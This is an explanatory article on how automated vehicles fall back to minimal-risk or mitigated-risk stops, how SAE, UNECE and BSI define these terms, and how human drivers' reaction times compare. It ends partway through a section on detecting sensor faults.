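# Fail-safe behaviour in automated driving: when a vehicle should stop, when it should hand back control, and how this compares with human drivers

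## What a safe default means for a moving vehicle

Fail-safe behaviour in automated driving is what a vehicle does when its automated driving system (ADS) can no longer carry on as normal. An ADS is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on, with no person supervising. A sensor may break, fog may come down, or the software may be unable to interpret the road ahead. The vehicle then needs a reasonably safe fallback, which is usually to stop, sometimes after a person in the driver's seat has had a chance to take over. Engineers call the driving that leads to the stop a minimal-risk manoeuvre (MRM), and the resulting stopped state a minimal-risk condition (MRC). Both terms can suggest more safety than the vehicle achieves, and the bodies that define them do not fully agree on what they mean.

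Most machinery has an obvious safe default, which is to switch it off. When the power to a lathe is cut, the spindle runs down and the danger ends. A car at speed has no safe state it can reach so easily. At 130 km/h it covers 36 metres every second. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) rules for approving automated lane-keeping systems on motorways, limits braking in an ordinary minimal-risk stop to 4 m/s². At that rate the car takes nine seconds and about 163 metres to stop (the distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration). Until it stops, something must keep it in its lane and clear of other traffic. It is then stationary on a road where other vehicles may still be travelling at 130 km/h.

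Engineers distinguish systems that stop working after a fault from systems that continue. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, take their definitions from an earlier taxonomy by Stolte and colleagues. A fail-safe system ceases its function after a fault and moves to a well-defined condition that keeps it in a safe state, meaning one that poses no unreasonable risk. A fail-degraded system stays in a safe state while working below its normal performance. Fail-operational is a broader term for any system that keeps working after a part has failed, perhaps with reduced ability.

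A car cannot be fail-safe as simply as a lathe can, because it is dangerous for a car to cease driving at 130 km/h. For the whole vehicle to fail safely, enough of its parts (power, steering, brakes, computing and some of the sensors) must be fail-operational for as long as the stop takes. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016, gives an example in which a vehicle loses its primary electrical supply and the ADS uses a backup source to bring it to a minimal-risk condition.

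### Who must act

SAE International, an association of engineers, also defined the levels of driving automation, which run from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a typically skilled person could drive). The levels divide up what SAE International calls the dynamic driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or route. Every system below Level 5 also has an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. Fallback is what a person or the ADS does when a relevant part fails or the vehicle leaves that domain. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for safe stopping, and they differ mainly in who has to perform the fallback.

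At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the human is still the driver and supervises it constantly. If something breaks, the driver immediately takes over all of the driving and stops the car if necessary.

At Level 3 the ADS performs the entire driving task, and the person becomes a fallback user, who need not watch the road but must be ready to drive when asked. The ADS asks by issuing a takeover request, after which it must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds. The user then decides whether the car has to stop. In one of SAE International's examples, a traffic-jam system meets a crash scene that it cannot handle, and the user takes the wheel and steers round it, so the car never enters a minimal-risk condition. The fallback user must also react to faults that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a burst tyre, even if the system issues no request. The design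 assigns this role, so a user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the fallback user.

At Level 4 the automated driving system (ADS) performs the fallback itself, and the people on board are passengers. The system may request that one of them take over, but the vehicle must remain safe if nobody does. A Level 4 vehicle with a serious fault might switch on its hazard lights, move to the shoulder, perhaps at reduced speed in "limp-home mode", then park and summon help.

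As a last resort, a vehicle may use what SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy. This brings the vehicle to a controlled stop along its current path, either because a Level 3 user has not responded or because a catastrophe has completely disabled the ADS. SAE classes the strategy as a function of the vehicle, not of the ADS, and does not count the resulting stop as a minimal-risk condition.

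### Three sets of definitions

Like SAE International and UNECE, the British standards body BSI publishes a vocabulary of automated driving. It has separate entries for the end state (*Minimal risk condition*, BSI, 2023) and the manoeuvre (BSI, 2023).

| | SAE International | UNECE, Regulation No. 157 | BSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manoeuvre | No separate definition; "fallback" covers the response | A procedure that aims to minimise risks in traffic | A manoeuvre to achieve the minimal-risk condition |
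| Who may perform it | The user or the ADS | The system only | The driving automation system, a human driver or a remote driver |
| The end state | A stable, stopped condition | No separate definition; standstill in a "target stop area" | A stable, stopped condition |
| What sets it off | The trip cannot or should not continue | No response to a takeover request, or a severe failure | The trip cannot continue |
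| The harm in view | A crash | Risk to occupants and other road users | A collision or other loss |

All three definitions now have the vehicle end up stationary, but SAE and BSI added this only recently. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) quotes the SAE wording of the time, which mentioned only "a condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. SAE added the words "stable, stopped" in its 2021 edition. BSI's first version, of January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is lowest, and its June 2020 version changed this to a stable, stopped condition. A car driving towards a depot at walking pace could arguably have met the older definitions, but the current ones allow slow driving only as a step towards stopping. UNECE allows one exception to the standstill, when the driver takes over during the manoeuvre.

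The definitions differ more over who may act. If a driver feels a tyre burst, grabs the wheel and pulls onto the hard shoulder, SAE International would say the driver has performed the fallback and achieved a minimal-risk condition, and BSI would say the driver has carried out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Under UNECE Regulation No. 157, the driver's action is not a minimal-risk manoeuvre, because the term covers only what the system does automatically. Brettin and colleagues find the same disagreement elsewhere. The standard ISO 21448 names no actor, the technical report ISO/TR 4804 makes the manoeuvre a capability of the ADS, and one earlier design assigns it to a separate subsystem. Brettin and colleagues assign it to any system capable of performing it.

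UNECE and SAE International also differ on how to classify a stop when the driver doesn't respond. Suppose a Level 3 car issues a takeover request, nobody answers, and the car brakes to a halt in its lane. Under UNECE's rules, this is a minimal-risk manoeuvre. SAE International gives this kind of stop as its example of a failure mitigation strategy, which it treats as separate from both the fallback and the minimal-risk condition. Anyone comparing how often different vehicles "reach a minimal-risk condition" therefore needs to know which definition each count uses.

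### Minimal is not the same as acceptable

The minimal-risk condition is the stopped state with the lowest risk, counting the risk of getting there, among those a vehicle can still reach. A condition is acceptable if its risk is at or below a threshold that society or a regulator tolerates. The minimal-risk condition may not be acceptable, because even the lowest available risk can exceed that threshold. A fault reduces the number of states the vehicle can reach, so the lowest available risk either stays the same or rises.

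Stolte and colleagues also distinguished a minimal-risk condition from a safe state. A minimal-risk condition may exceed the accepted risk threshold, in which case it is not a safe state. Brettin and colleagues adopt this distinction and support it with an earlier study, in which several of them simulated a remotely driven car that loses its radio connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking rate and the following vehicle's reaction time, and concluded that, on their assumptions, straight-line braking counts as unsafe. The study shows that a car can create an unreasonable risk even when it follows its fallback exactly as designed, but it covers one scenario with a conceptual risk assessment, so it cannot show how often such stops do harm. Brettin and colleagues add that a vehicle that simply brakes, without analysing its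 surroundings, has not performed a minimal-risk manoeuvre, although it may still end up in a minimal-risk condition, as it may after any other manoeuvre.

Regulation No. 157 applies a comparative test to the stop and a threshold test to the activated system as a whole. UNECE requires the vehicle to stop in a place that offers "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances", which include system failures. It also requires the activated system to be free from unreasonable risk. A manufacturer therefore cannot defend a system merely by showing that each stop was the best one available, because the system still fails the threshold test if the best available stop is too often a bad one.

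The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised a related objection to SAE International's wording in January 2022, on the website of the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. SAE lets the form of a Level 4 minimal-risk condition vary with the type and extent of the system failure. Walker Smith argues that this makes the standard depend on the ADS being judged. If the minimal-risk condition is whatever state a given ADS can reach in its present circumstances, the ADS always reaches it. Because Level 4 is defined by reaching that condition unaided, any system that reliably stops somehow would then be Level 4, even if all it can do is stop in a live traffic lane, and Level 3 would cease to exist.

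His remedy is to split the term in two. The attainable MRC is the state that the vehicle can reach given the limits of the ADS, of the rest of the vehicle and of the road. The expected MRC is the state that it should reach given the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the road, leaving the limits of the ADS out of account. Walker Smith works through three cases, all involving a Level 4 system:

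- A driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and the car cannot get to the shoulder. A stop in the lane, with hazard lights on and a call for help, is both the attainable and the expected condition. A perfect ADS could have done no better.
- A blizzard or a crash suddenly makes a narrow road impassable for everyone. Again the two conditions coincide in the lane.
- A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, and the ADS can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. A stop in the lane may be the best it can attain. The expected condition is still the shoulder, because the car can roll and steer and the road is open. The ADS has failed.

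In the notation above, the expected condition is the least risky one that a sound ADS could reach with this vehicle on this road, and the attainable condition is the least risky one that the actual ADS can still reach. The attainable condition can therefore never be less risky than the expected one, and any gap between them reflects what the ADS has lost or never had. A cheap system without a backup power supply is held to the same target as a well-built one. At a minimum, the vehicle should stop outside any active travel lane unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. The person must meet that expectation at Level 3, and the ADS must meet it at Level 4.

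Walker Smith does not think every such failure deserves blame. A human driver who has a heart attack may also stop in the lane, and safety engineering assumes that parts will sometimes fail. He sees a difference, though, because nobody can redesign the human driver. He also admits that his distinction between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle is hard to make. A brake actuator might belong to either, and a vehicle built for automation from the start may integrate the systems too closely to separate them. He answers that SAE International already relies on this distinction when it assigns failure mitigation to the vehicle and fallback to the ADS.

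SAE International has a partial defence against the charge of circularity. It states that a feature that reaches a minimal-risk condition in only some circumstances is still Level 3, and it classifies a lane stop after an unanswered takeover request as failure mitigation. Yet it also accepts that a Level 4 minimal-risk condition may be a stop within the current travel path. Walker Smith's objection therefore still holds, because the same stop in the same lane can count as success at Level 4 and as failure mitigation at Level 3, and the manufacturer determines the level. The standard he proposes, "expected", is fairer to the ADS than "attainable", but it does not mean acceptable any more than "minimal" did. The car with the broken driveshaft has met its expected condition and is still stationary in heavy traffic.

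### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

The newest UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead of "minimal-risk condition", the term used in most other texts. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted these rules in June 2026 as Regulation No. 185, on the approval of vehicles with an ADS, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules and their drafting papers.

GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal of 12 May 2026 that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in an annex table of the draft regulation, and it lists the same change for a parallel global technical regulation. Neither summary gives a reason. The new wording predates these amendments, since a paper that SAE submitted on 26 April already discussed failure "to achieve a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs. Drafters did explain an earlier choice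 of adjective. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated driving* (2020) reports that in February 2020 a UN working group preferred "minimal" to "minimum" because the manoeuvre responds to road conditions and to the best available solutions.

"Mitigated" plausibly means only that the vehicle has lowered the risk, not that no other state would have lowered it further. The surrounding papers fit that reading, though they do not prove it. SAE's April paper points out that the text requires no report when a vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe stop location, and that the regulation does not define such a location. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a vehicle at a full stop with its parking brake on, whether in a traffic lane, on a shoulder or in a parking spot. The new word is therefore more accurate than the old one, but it does not set a stricter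 standard for the stop. The threshold again applies to the whole system, since manufacturers must demonstrate that their ADS poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026).

China has kept the older language. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July 2026 and in force for new vehicle types from July 2027, requires a "minimum risk maneuver". For a Level 3 system, the maneuver is meant to stop the vehicle at the roadside, or at least within its current lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

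### A motorway car loses its forward sensor

A car is travelling at 130 km/h on a dry motorway with a clear hard shoulder when its forward radar stops returning usable data. Its engine, brakes and steering still work.

If the car has a Level 2 system, the driver is already watching the road, so the system may switch off when it fails. In SAE International's example, a steering aid loses a camera, displays a warning and disengages at once. The driver continues manually, and the car may not stop.

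Under Regulation No. 157, the loss of a single sensor in a Level 3 system is an ordinary failure, and becomes a severe one only if something else also affects safe operation. The system must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects the fault, and it keeps driving in the meantime, more slowly if necessary. If the driver doesn't respond, the minimal-risk manoeuvre may begin no earlier than ten seconds after the request. A car that held a speed of 130 km/h for those ten seconds and then braked at 4 m/s² would travel 361 metres before braking and 163 metres while braking, a total of more than half a kilometre in 19 seconds, using only its remaining sensors. Slowing down early shortens the distance, but the system must still drive competently for a long stretch without the failed sensor. If that sensor was the radar and no other sensor can detect hazards far enough ahead, the system has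 no safe default.

A Level 4 system does not wait for a human to take over. BSI gives a similar example, in which a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway may move to the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and switch on its hazard lights. Here the attainable condition is the same as the expected one, so the ADS has performed as required.

Now suppose the fault has also disabled the sensors on the shoulder side. The ADS cannot detect whether the way across is clear, so it stops in its lane. The Level 4 car has reached a minimal-risk condition by SAE International's definition. A Level 3 car that did the same could satisfy UNECE's rule for the stop, because the rule takes system failures into account. The ADS has failed on Walker Smith's terms, because one without the fault would have reached the shoulder. The car may be in a safe state if the road is empty and approaching drivers can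 see it from far away, but it almost certainly is not if it has stopped just beyond a crest in heavy traffic, even though every other option left to it was worse.

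## How human drivers respond to the unexpected

A car stopped just beyond a crest is dangerous because the next driver needs time to see it, realise that it is stationary and react. The time human drivers need matters to automated driving because it determines how much danger a stopped vehicle creates for the traffic behind it, and because engineers and regulators can compare a machine's response with it.

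Researchers have traditionally split the response into detecting an object, identifying it, deciding what to do, and moving a foot or the steering wheel. Perception-response time covers all these stages, from when the hazard becomes visible to when the driver starts to brake or steer. If the object first appears at the edge of vision, the driver must also shift their eyes to it, which takes about a third of a second in good daylight, according to Green's *Let's Get Real About Perception-Response Time*, a guide for people who reconstruct road accidents. Identifying a stationary car can be slow because it looks much like a moving one from far away. AASHTO (1994), the association of American state highway officials, explains that drivers must relate the object to walls, trees or bridges beside the road before they can tell that it is standing still.

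In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) use a computer model of a driver, tuned by hand to match human data, to illustrate how reaction time divides into steps. In one simulated run, two cars travel at 54 km/h, 1.5 seconds apart, and the front car brakes hard. The modelled driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to conclude that the current plan is inadequate, and 0.2 seconds to move the foot between pedals. The 1.4-second total is realistic for a human, although nobody has measured the separate steps in real drivers.

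### What the classic studies measured

In 1986, Paul Olson and Michael Sivak published the experiment that accident investigators quote most. Green describes how it worked. The 64 drivers knew only that they were in a study of driver behaviour. They drove along a quiet rural road in daylight, at 43 to 50 km/h, with an experimenter in the back seat. After 10 to 15 minutes they climbed a hill and saw a block of foam in their lane, about 46 metres ahead. Instruments recorded where they released the accelerator and pressed the brake. To find out when each driver had first seen the block, Olson and Sivak had the drivers repeat the route and point to the place, although the block was no longer a surprise by then.

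Green thinks this design produced short times because the drivers were fresh and knew someone was watching them. The block also appeared suddenly, in good light, where they were already looking, and they were going too slowly to fear losing control. Olson himself accepted that ordinary drivers would probably take longer. However, the drivers had more than three seconds before they would reach the block, which would have lengthened their times by leaving them under little pressure to hurry. Fambro, Koppa and colleagues (1998), in *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, ran four braking studies and also found a mean of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object.

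It is hard to test how large numbers of drivers react to a surprise. In *Driver's brake-reaction times*, Johansson and Rumar stopped 321 drivers on the open highway and told them that they would hear a signal to brake within the next ten kilometres. They tested only five drivers with completely unexpected signals. Green's 2000 review, *How long does it take to stop?*, pooled many earlier experiments and proposed typical brake reaction times for three degrees of expectation. *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) summarises these values.

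Newer work uses recordings of ordinary driving. The largest public collection comes from the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2), in which more than 3,000 Americans drove cars fitted with cameras and sensors in their daily lives. Wood and Zhang (2021), in *Evaluating Relationships between Perception-Reaction Times, Emergency Deceleration Rates, and Crash Outcomes*, extracted 2,971 crashes and near-crashes from it. They measured reaction time from the start of the event, whether or not the driver had noticed anything, and kept distracted drivers in the sample. They also cite a similar earlier analysis from a study of 100 instrumented cars.

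| Study | What the drivers faced | Typical time | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and Sivak, 1986 | Foam block on a hill, in daylight | 1.1 s (median) | 0.8 to 1.6 s (5th to 95th percentile) |
| Green's review, 2000 | A signal they fully expected | 0.70 to 0.75 s | |
| Green's review, 2000 | An unexpected but common signal, such as brake lights | 1.25 s | |
| Green's review, 2000 | A surprise, such as an object moving into their path | 1.5 s | |
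| 100-car study | Real traffic, including distracted drivers | 1.45 s (mean) | Standard deviation 1.07 s |
| Wood and Zhang | Real crashes and near-crashes, including distracted drivers | 1.66 s (mean) | Standard deviation 1.36 s |

Mean response times differ less than the spreads around them. In the SHRP2 events, the standard deviation is nearly as large as the mean, and the slowest driver took 6.9 seconds to respond. Slower responses are also associated with worse outcomes. Wood and Zhang matched crashes with similar near-crashes and found that the drivers who crashed took 0.49 seconds longer on average to brake.

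### Stopping from 50 km/h

Half a second matters because the car travels at full speed until the driver brakes. The stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed, *t* the response time and *a* the deceleration. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres per second. American road designers assume a deceleration of 3.4 m/s² because about 90% of drivers brake at least that hard. At this rate, braking alone takes 28 metres from 50 km/h. The table uses response times of 0.75 seconds for a driver who fully expects to brake, 1.5 seconds for a surprised driver, and 2.5 seconds, which AASHTO allows when it sets how far ahead drivers must be able to see.

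| Response time | Distance before braking starts | Total stopping distance | Speed on reaching an obstacle 40 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 s | 10.4 m | 38.7 m | Stops just short of it |
| 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 49.1 m | 28 km/h |
| 2.5 s | 34.7 m | 63.0 m | 45 km/h |

A driver who braked twice as hard would stop 14 metres sooner. The quickest driver in the table travels 24 metres less than the slowest before braking.

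### Why there is no single reaction time

The Finnish researcher Heikki Summala objected to Green's typical values as soon as they appeared, pointing out that drivers respond to highly unexpected events in a second or less if the situation is urgent enough. Later evidence supports him. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which the car in front brakes. The average response time ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds between experiments, and the time gap between the two cars, a feature of the situation rather than the driver, explained 88% of that variation.

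It is also often unclear when a reaction time should start. Green gives the example of a driver on a fast road who sees a tollbooth a mile ahead. The driver will have to stop but does not need to brake for most of that mile, so it would be absurd to record a reaction time of 40 seconds. The same problem arises with brake lights, because a driver following another car towards a red light expects the car's brake lights to come on and may already be slowing down when they do.

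Markkula and colleagues used a different starting point to analyse rear-end crashes and near-crashes involving cars, trucks and buses, mostly from SHRP2. As a driver closes on the car in front, its image on the retina grows, which psychologists call looming. The image's growth rate divided by its size is roughly one over the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed), so a value of 0.2 per second means that about five seconds remain. For 142 drivers who had been looking away, looming had already passed 0.2 per second when they looked back. Of these, 141 started braking within a second of looking back, and the average was 0.42 seconds. Of the 122 drivers who were watching the road as the looming built up, 80 braked within a second of it reaching 0.2 per second, 20 braked before it did and 22 braked later.

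A driver who seems slow when timed from the onset of the brake lights can therefore be quick when timed from the moment the danger is clear. Markkula and colleagues discuss a bias in the sample. It contains only crashes and near-crashes, so it leaves out drivers who braked early enough to avoid both, and the true range of responses probably extends to earlier braking than the sample shows.

### Surprise as the trigger

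Engström and colleagues, who work at the driverless-car company Waymo, offer an account that covers both the effect of urgency and when to start timing a response. A driver always has some expectation of what other road users will do, for example that the car ahead will keep its speed. While events match that expectation, the driver has nothing to respond to. When something unexpected happens, the driver starts to gather evidence against the expectation, and responds once enough has accumulated. If the evidence arrives quickly, as when the car ahead brakes hard at close range, the driver responds quickly.

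The amount of evidence a driver needs before braking is a compromise between braking for every small movement of the car ahead and braking too late.

To put numbers on this, Engström and colleagues mark two moments in each event. The clock starts at the first surprising evidence that the driver could have seen. The second moment comes when the danger has become unmistakable, which for a car ahead they set at a looming rate of 0.05 radians per second. They call the interval between the two the ramp-up time. From 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes in SHRP2, all with drivers who were unimpaired and watching the road, they obtained this formula:

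response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The driver responds in 0.63 seconds if the danger is unmistakable at once, and in about 1.6 seconds if it takes two seconds to become unmistakable.

The fit is only moderate. The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time explains about 30% of the variation in response time between these events. Engström and colleagues also tested the formula on four published simulator experiments. It predicted 0.94 seconds where drivers had averaged 1.04, but only 2.36 seconds where they had averaged 3.16. It correctly identified the fastest and slowest experiments, which a fixed value of 1.25 seconds cannot do. People still have to judge from video what counts as surprising, and Engström and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.05 partly because it improved the fit. The formula applies only to emergencies that call for one immediate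 response.

A more mathematical version removes some of that judgement. A computer model trained on recorded driving predicts where another vehicle is likely to be a second later and gives each position a probability. The surprise at what then happens is the negative logarithm of its probability. If the prediction gave an event a probability of one half, the surprise is 0.7, and if it gave the event one chance in a hundred, the surprise is 4.6. The evidence *A* then grows according to

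d*A*/d*t* = *k s*(*t*) + *λA*(*t*) + *v*(*t*)

where *s* is the surprise, *k* sets how strongly it counts, *λ* lets old evidence leak away and *v* is random noise. The modelled driver acts when *A* reaches 1. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), propose using such measures on board automated vehicles as well as during development, to track how predictable road users are. Engström and colleagues have shown the full version working on a simulated cut-in, but they left a wider test of it for later. Waymo has a commercial interest in how people define a good human response, and Engström is also a co-author of much of the other recent work on the subject, so the account would benefit from tests by other groups.

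### A lead car that brakes gently, then hard

Suppose two cars are travelling at 72 km/h, 30 metres apart, towards a queue that both drivers can see. The lead car brakes, showing its brake lights, and slows at 1.5 m/s². Engström and colleagues treat braking of up to 3 m/s² as normal where drivers expect it. The driver behind expected the braking and slows at the same rate, so the gap stays at 30 metres. There is no response time to measure yet because nothing unexpected has happened.

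Two seconds later the lead car brakes at 6 m/s². Its brake lights are already on, so they give no new warning, and the following driver has to notice that the car ahead appears to be growing. For a car 1.8 metres wide, the growth becomes visible (at about 0.005 radians per second) roughly half a second after the hard braking begins, and response time is measured from that point. If the following driver changed nothing, the growth would reach 0.05 radians per second about 1.7 seconds later. The formula then gives a response time of 0.63 + 0.47 × 1.7, or 1.4 seconds. The following driver therefore brakes hard just under two seconds after the lead driver did, and if they also manage 6 m/s², they stop with about seven metres to spare.

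If the lead car had instead braked at 6 m/s² from the start, on an open road with no reason to slow down, the brake lights themselves would have been surprising, and the formula would give a response about 1.5 seconds after they came on. In the first case, nearly four seconds passed between the lights and the hard braking. An investigator who timed both drivers from the brake lights would conclude that the first driver had been dangerously slow, although both were attentive and responded about 1.5 seconds after the first sign of trouble.

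### Slowing early, swerving and freezing

Good drivers avoid many emergencies by slowing down before they know whether they need to. At high speed, drivers often brake in two stages, pressing the pedal partway and watching what happens before committing to a full stop. Green attributes this to the fear of losing control. In *The Field of Safe Motion*, Johnson, Engström and Victor try to measure another part of this skill by calculating whether a driver has a collision-free way out at any moment, allowing for what the driver can physically do and what other road users might foreseeably do.

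When the car ahead causes an emergency, nearly every driver who sees it brakes. In 323 rear-end events that Markkula and colleagues examined, 309 drivers braked, some of whom also steered. Four only steered, and ten did nothing and crashed. The count excludes drivers who were still looking away when they hit the car in front, which may explain why police reports suggest that doing nothing is more common.

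Steering is sometimes a better response to a sudden obstacle than braking alone. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuver* (2021) describes a 1995 simulator study by Adams, Flannagan and Sivak in which a rock suddenly appeared in the road. Drivers who had no warning did best when they braked and steered, next best when they only steered, and never avoided the rock by braking alone. Steering was unusually safe in this study because the rock was small and there was no oncoming traffic. Even so, Green reports that drivers often have avoidable collisions because they brake when they should have steered, or because they swerve into the path of the other vehicle.

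Drivers do worst when no way out looks safe. In *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025), volunteers in a simulator at the University of Leeds met an oncoming car that suddenly steered towards their lane. Schumann and colleagues report that when the car cut across at a sharp angle, most drivers escaped by steering towards the opposite lane. When it came only partly into their lane, they usually passed it on the shoulder side. When it headed straight for them at an angle in between, most of them crashed. The time available was the same in all three versions, and drivers typically took 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to respond. Johnson and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers' uncertainty about which side would be clear.

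Schumann and colleagues' computer model crashed in 82% of runs of the same version. When it could evaluate ten times as many possible manoeuvres, it crashed in 52%. A driver who could think faster would probably do better too, but would still not know where the other car was going. In one simulated crash, the modelled driver steered towards the shoulder. This made sense at the time, because cars that drift out of their lane usually go back, but it looks like a mistake given where the oncoming car went. Some of the steering that investigators later call wrong must also have made sense at the time.

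Some drivers do nothing. Green describes a driver who finds a tractor-trailer across the whole road, with oncoming traffic to the left, a ditch to the right and too little room to stop. People who face only bad options hesitate, and some hit the trailer before they choose one. Investigators then tend to assume the driver was asleep.

Even a driver who makes the right choice may carry it out badly. According to Visual Expert, the website that carries Green's guide, high arousal speeds up large movements but impairs fine ones. The best figures come from motorcyclists. In 35% of the 576 crashes covered by *Human error in motorcycle crashes* (2021), the rider took no evasive action. Of the riders who did act, 82% chose the right manoeuvre, but within that group, 43% of those who braked and 38% of those who swerved did it poorly. Braking a motorcycle is harder than braking a car, so these rates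 should not be applied to car drivers.

Despite these failures, human drivers have a great strength in their use of context. They expect the car ahead to slow for a downhill stretch, a merging vehicle or a queue, so they are ready when it does. They also read other people. Markkula, Madigan and Merat write in *Explaining human interactions on the road* that road users draw on their full range of communicative abilities. For example, if a police officer waves traffic through a red light, a driver who sees the gesture expects cars to cross on red and slows down for them, while a driver who misses it is surprised. This is an inference from the surprise-based account, not an experimental result. In *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance*, Wann expects such interactions with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians to test automated vehicles as they move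 into complex inner-city streets.

### The attentive driver and the average driver

Distraction delays a response mainly because the driver is not looking. Engström and colleagues reviewed 55 rear-end crashes and near-crashes in which the driver responded, and in 14 of them the driver had looked away between the first sign of danger and the response. Once drivers look back, they can respond very quickly, taking 0.42 seconds on average in Markkula and colleagues' data. MIT News reports that people needed 390 to 600 milliseconds to detect and react to a hazard after a single glance at the road, and that younger drivers detected it nearly twice as fast as older ones. Drivers who must resume control from an automated system have more to do than detect and react to a hazard.

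Fatigue differs in that a tired driver can look straight at a hazard and still miss it. Green notes that people's ability to detect things typically starts to fall within half an hour of beginning a monotonous task. He also cites a study of long-haul truck drivers in which accidents correlated with the early morning hours, not with how long the driver had been awake. Olson and Sivak's volunteers had neither problem, because they had been driving for 10 to 15 minutes in daylight.

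Recordings of real driving provide weaker evidence on alcohol, because drunkenness is hard to recognise on video. Engström and colleagues removed every driver marked as impaired in the SHRP2 records, but acknowledge that they may have missed some. Green adds that alcohol and distraction do more harm when a task is already demanding, such as in poor visibility or a confusing scene. A simple braking test would therefore understate the effect of alcohol in those conditions.

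Including such drivers changes the human benchmark considerably. Wood and Zhang, who included them, estimate that 10% of drivers in near-crashes at 50 km/h take longer than about 2.8 seconds to brake. Engström and colleagues excluded them because they wanted to describe an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Suppose an ADS brakes 1.5 seconds after the car ahead does something surprising. That is slightly quicker than the SHRP2 average of 1.66 seconds, even if the two times are not measured from exactly the same moment. But if the danger took only half a second to become unmistakable, the formula for attentive drivers gives a response time of 0.87 seconds. At 50 km/h, the attentive driver would have started braking almost nine metres earlier than the ADS.

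## Recognising that the system can no longer drive safely

To start its fallback, an ADS must detect that its own driving has become unreliable, which is harder than detecting that it needs to brake. It often has to do this with the same sensors and software that are causing the problem. No single signal reveals every such problem, so engineers combine several kinds of monitor, each of which misses some failures.

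### What can trigger the fallback

In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal-risk manoeuvre, drawn from outside sources and their own experience.

| Group | Reasons |
|---|---|
| Failures inside the ODD: the vehicle | Its own accident; a hardware fault, including in the sensors; a software error; loss of internal power; unexpected manoeuvres or violent interference by occupants |
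| Failures inside the ODD: communications | A long loss of the radio link; a short but impermissible loss, including dead spots; failure of the traffic management system, including through cyberattack |
| Failures inside the ODD: the surroundings | Heavy rain, snow or extreme temperatures; floods or landslides; flash ice; fog banks; objects on the road; poor markings or heavy dirt; roadworks with special signals; other people's traffic violations; accidents and jams |
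| Reaching or passing the limits of the ODD | Continuing in violation of traffic rules; leaving the ODD without the driver taking over; no reliable information from the sensors; incorrect markings or signals |
| Events the designers did not consider | Temporary outside instructions; foreseeable hazards that the designers overlooked; hazards more severe than they assumed; events beyond imagination or dismissed as too improbable; changed conditions that no update has covered; incorrect behaviour by occupants |

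The first two groups, failures and ODD limits, follow existing standards. Kröger and Brettin added the third to cover careless passengers, who are neither a vehicle failure nor an ODD limit, and events that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. They do not claim that the list is complete, and the boundaries between the groups are not fixed. Heavy rain appears among the failures inside the ODD, but a manufacturer that writes a rainfall limit into the ODD would move it to the second group.

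The groups differ in how easily a vehicle can detect them. Engineers can write a test for low voltage or heavy rain, but not for an event they never thought of. The vehicle can detect such an event only indirectly, for example because the sensor data look unfamiliar or other road users stop behaving as predicted.

Kröger and Brettin also used chains of yes-or-no questions to work out what would happen next for five of the reasons. In most cases the vehicle could start its manoeuvre and reach a minimal-risk condition. In some, it would have kept driving in conditions that broke traffic rules or its own design limits, so they asked whether someone outside the vehicle needs to monitor it continuously. The exercise consisted of two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people, so it identifies possible gaps but doesn't measure how common they are.

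### Self-checks and redundant sensors

The most basic monitor checks whether the power supply holds its voltage, the computers respond and the sensors deliver data on time. It easily detects a dead sensor but can miss one that delivers wrong data on time.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into five classes: hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined. The accompanying software adds 94 kinds of simulated fault to recorded sensor data. To simulate a crash in a sensor's driver software, it outputs an empty scan for lidar, which is hard to overlook, but repeats the last good image for a camera. A system that checks only whether images are arriving would accept a frozen picture of an empty road. Another simulated fault delays camera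 or lidar data by up to 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 29 metres.

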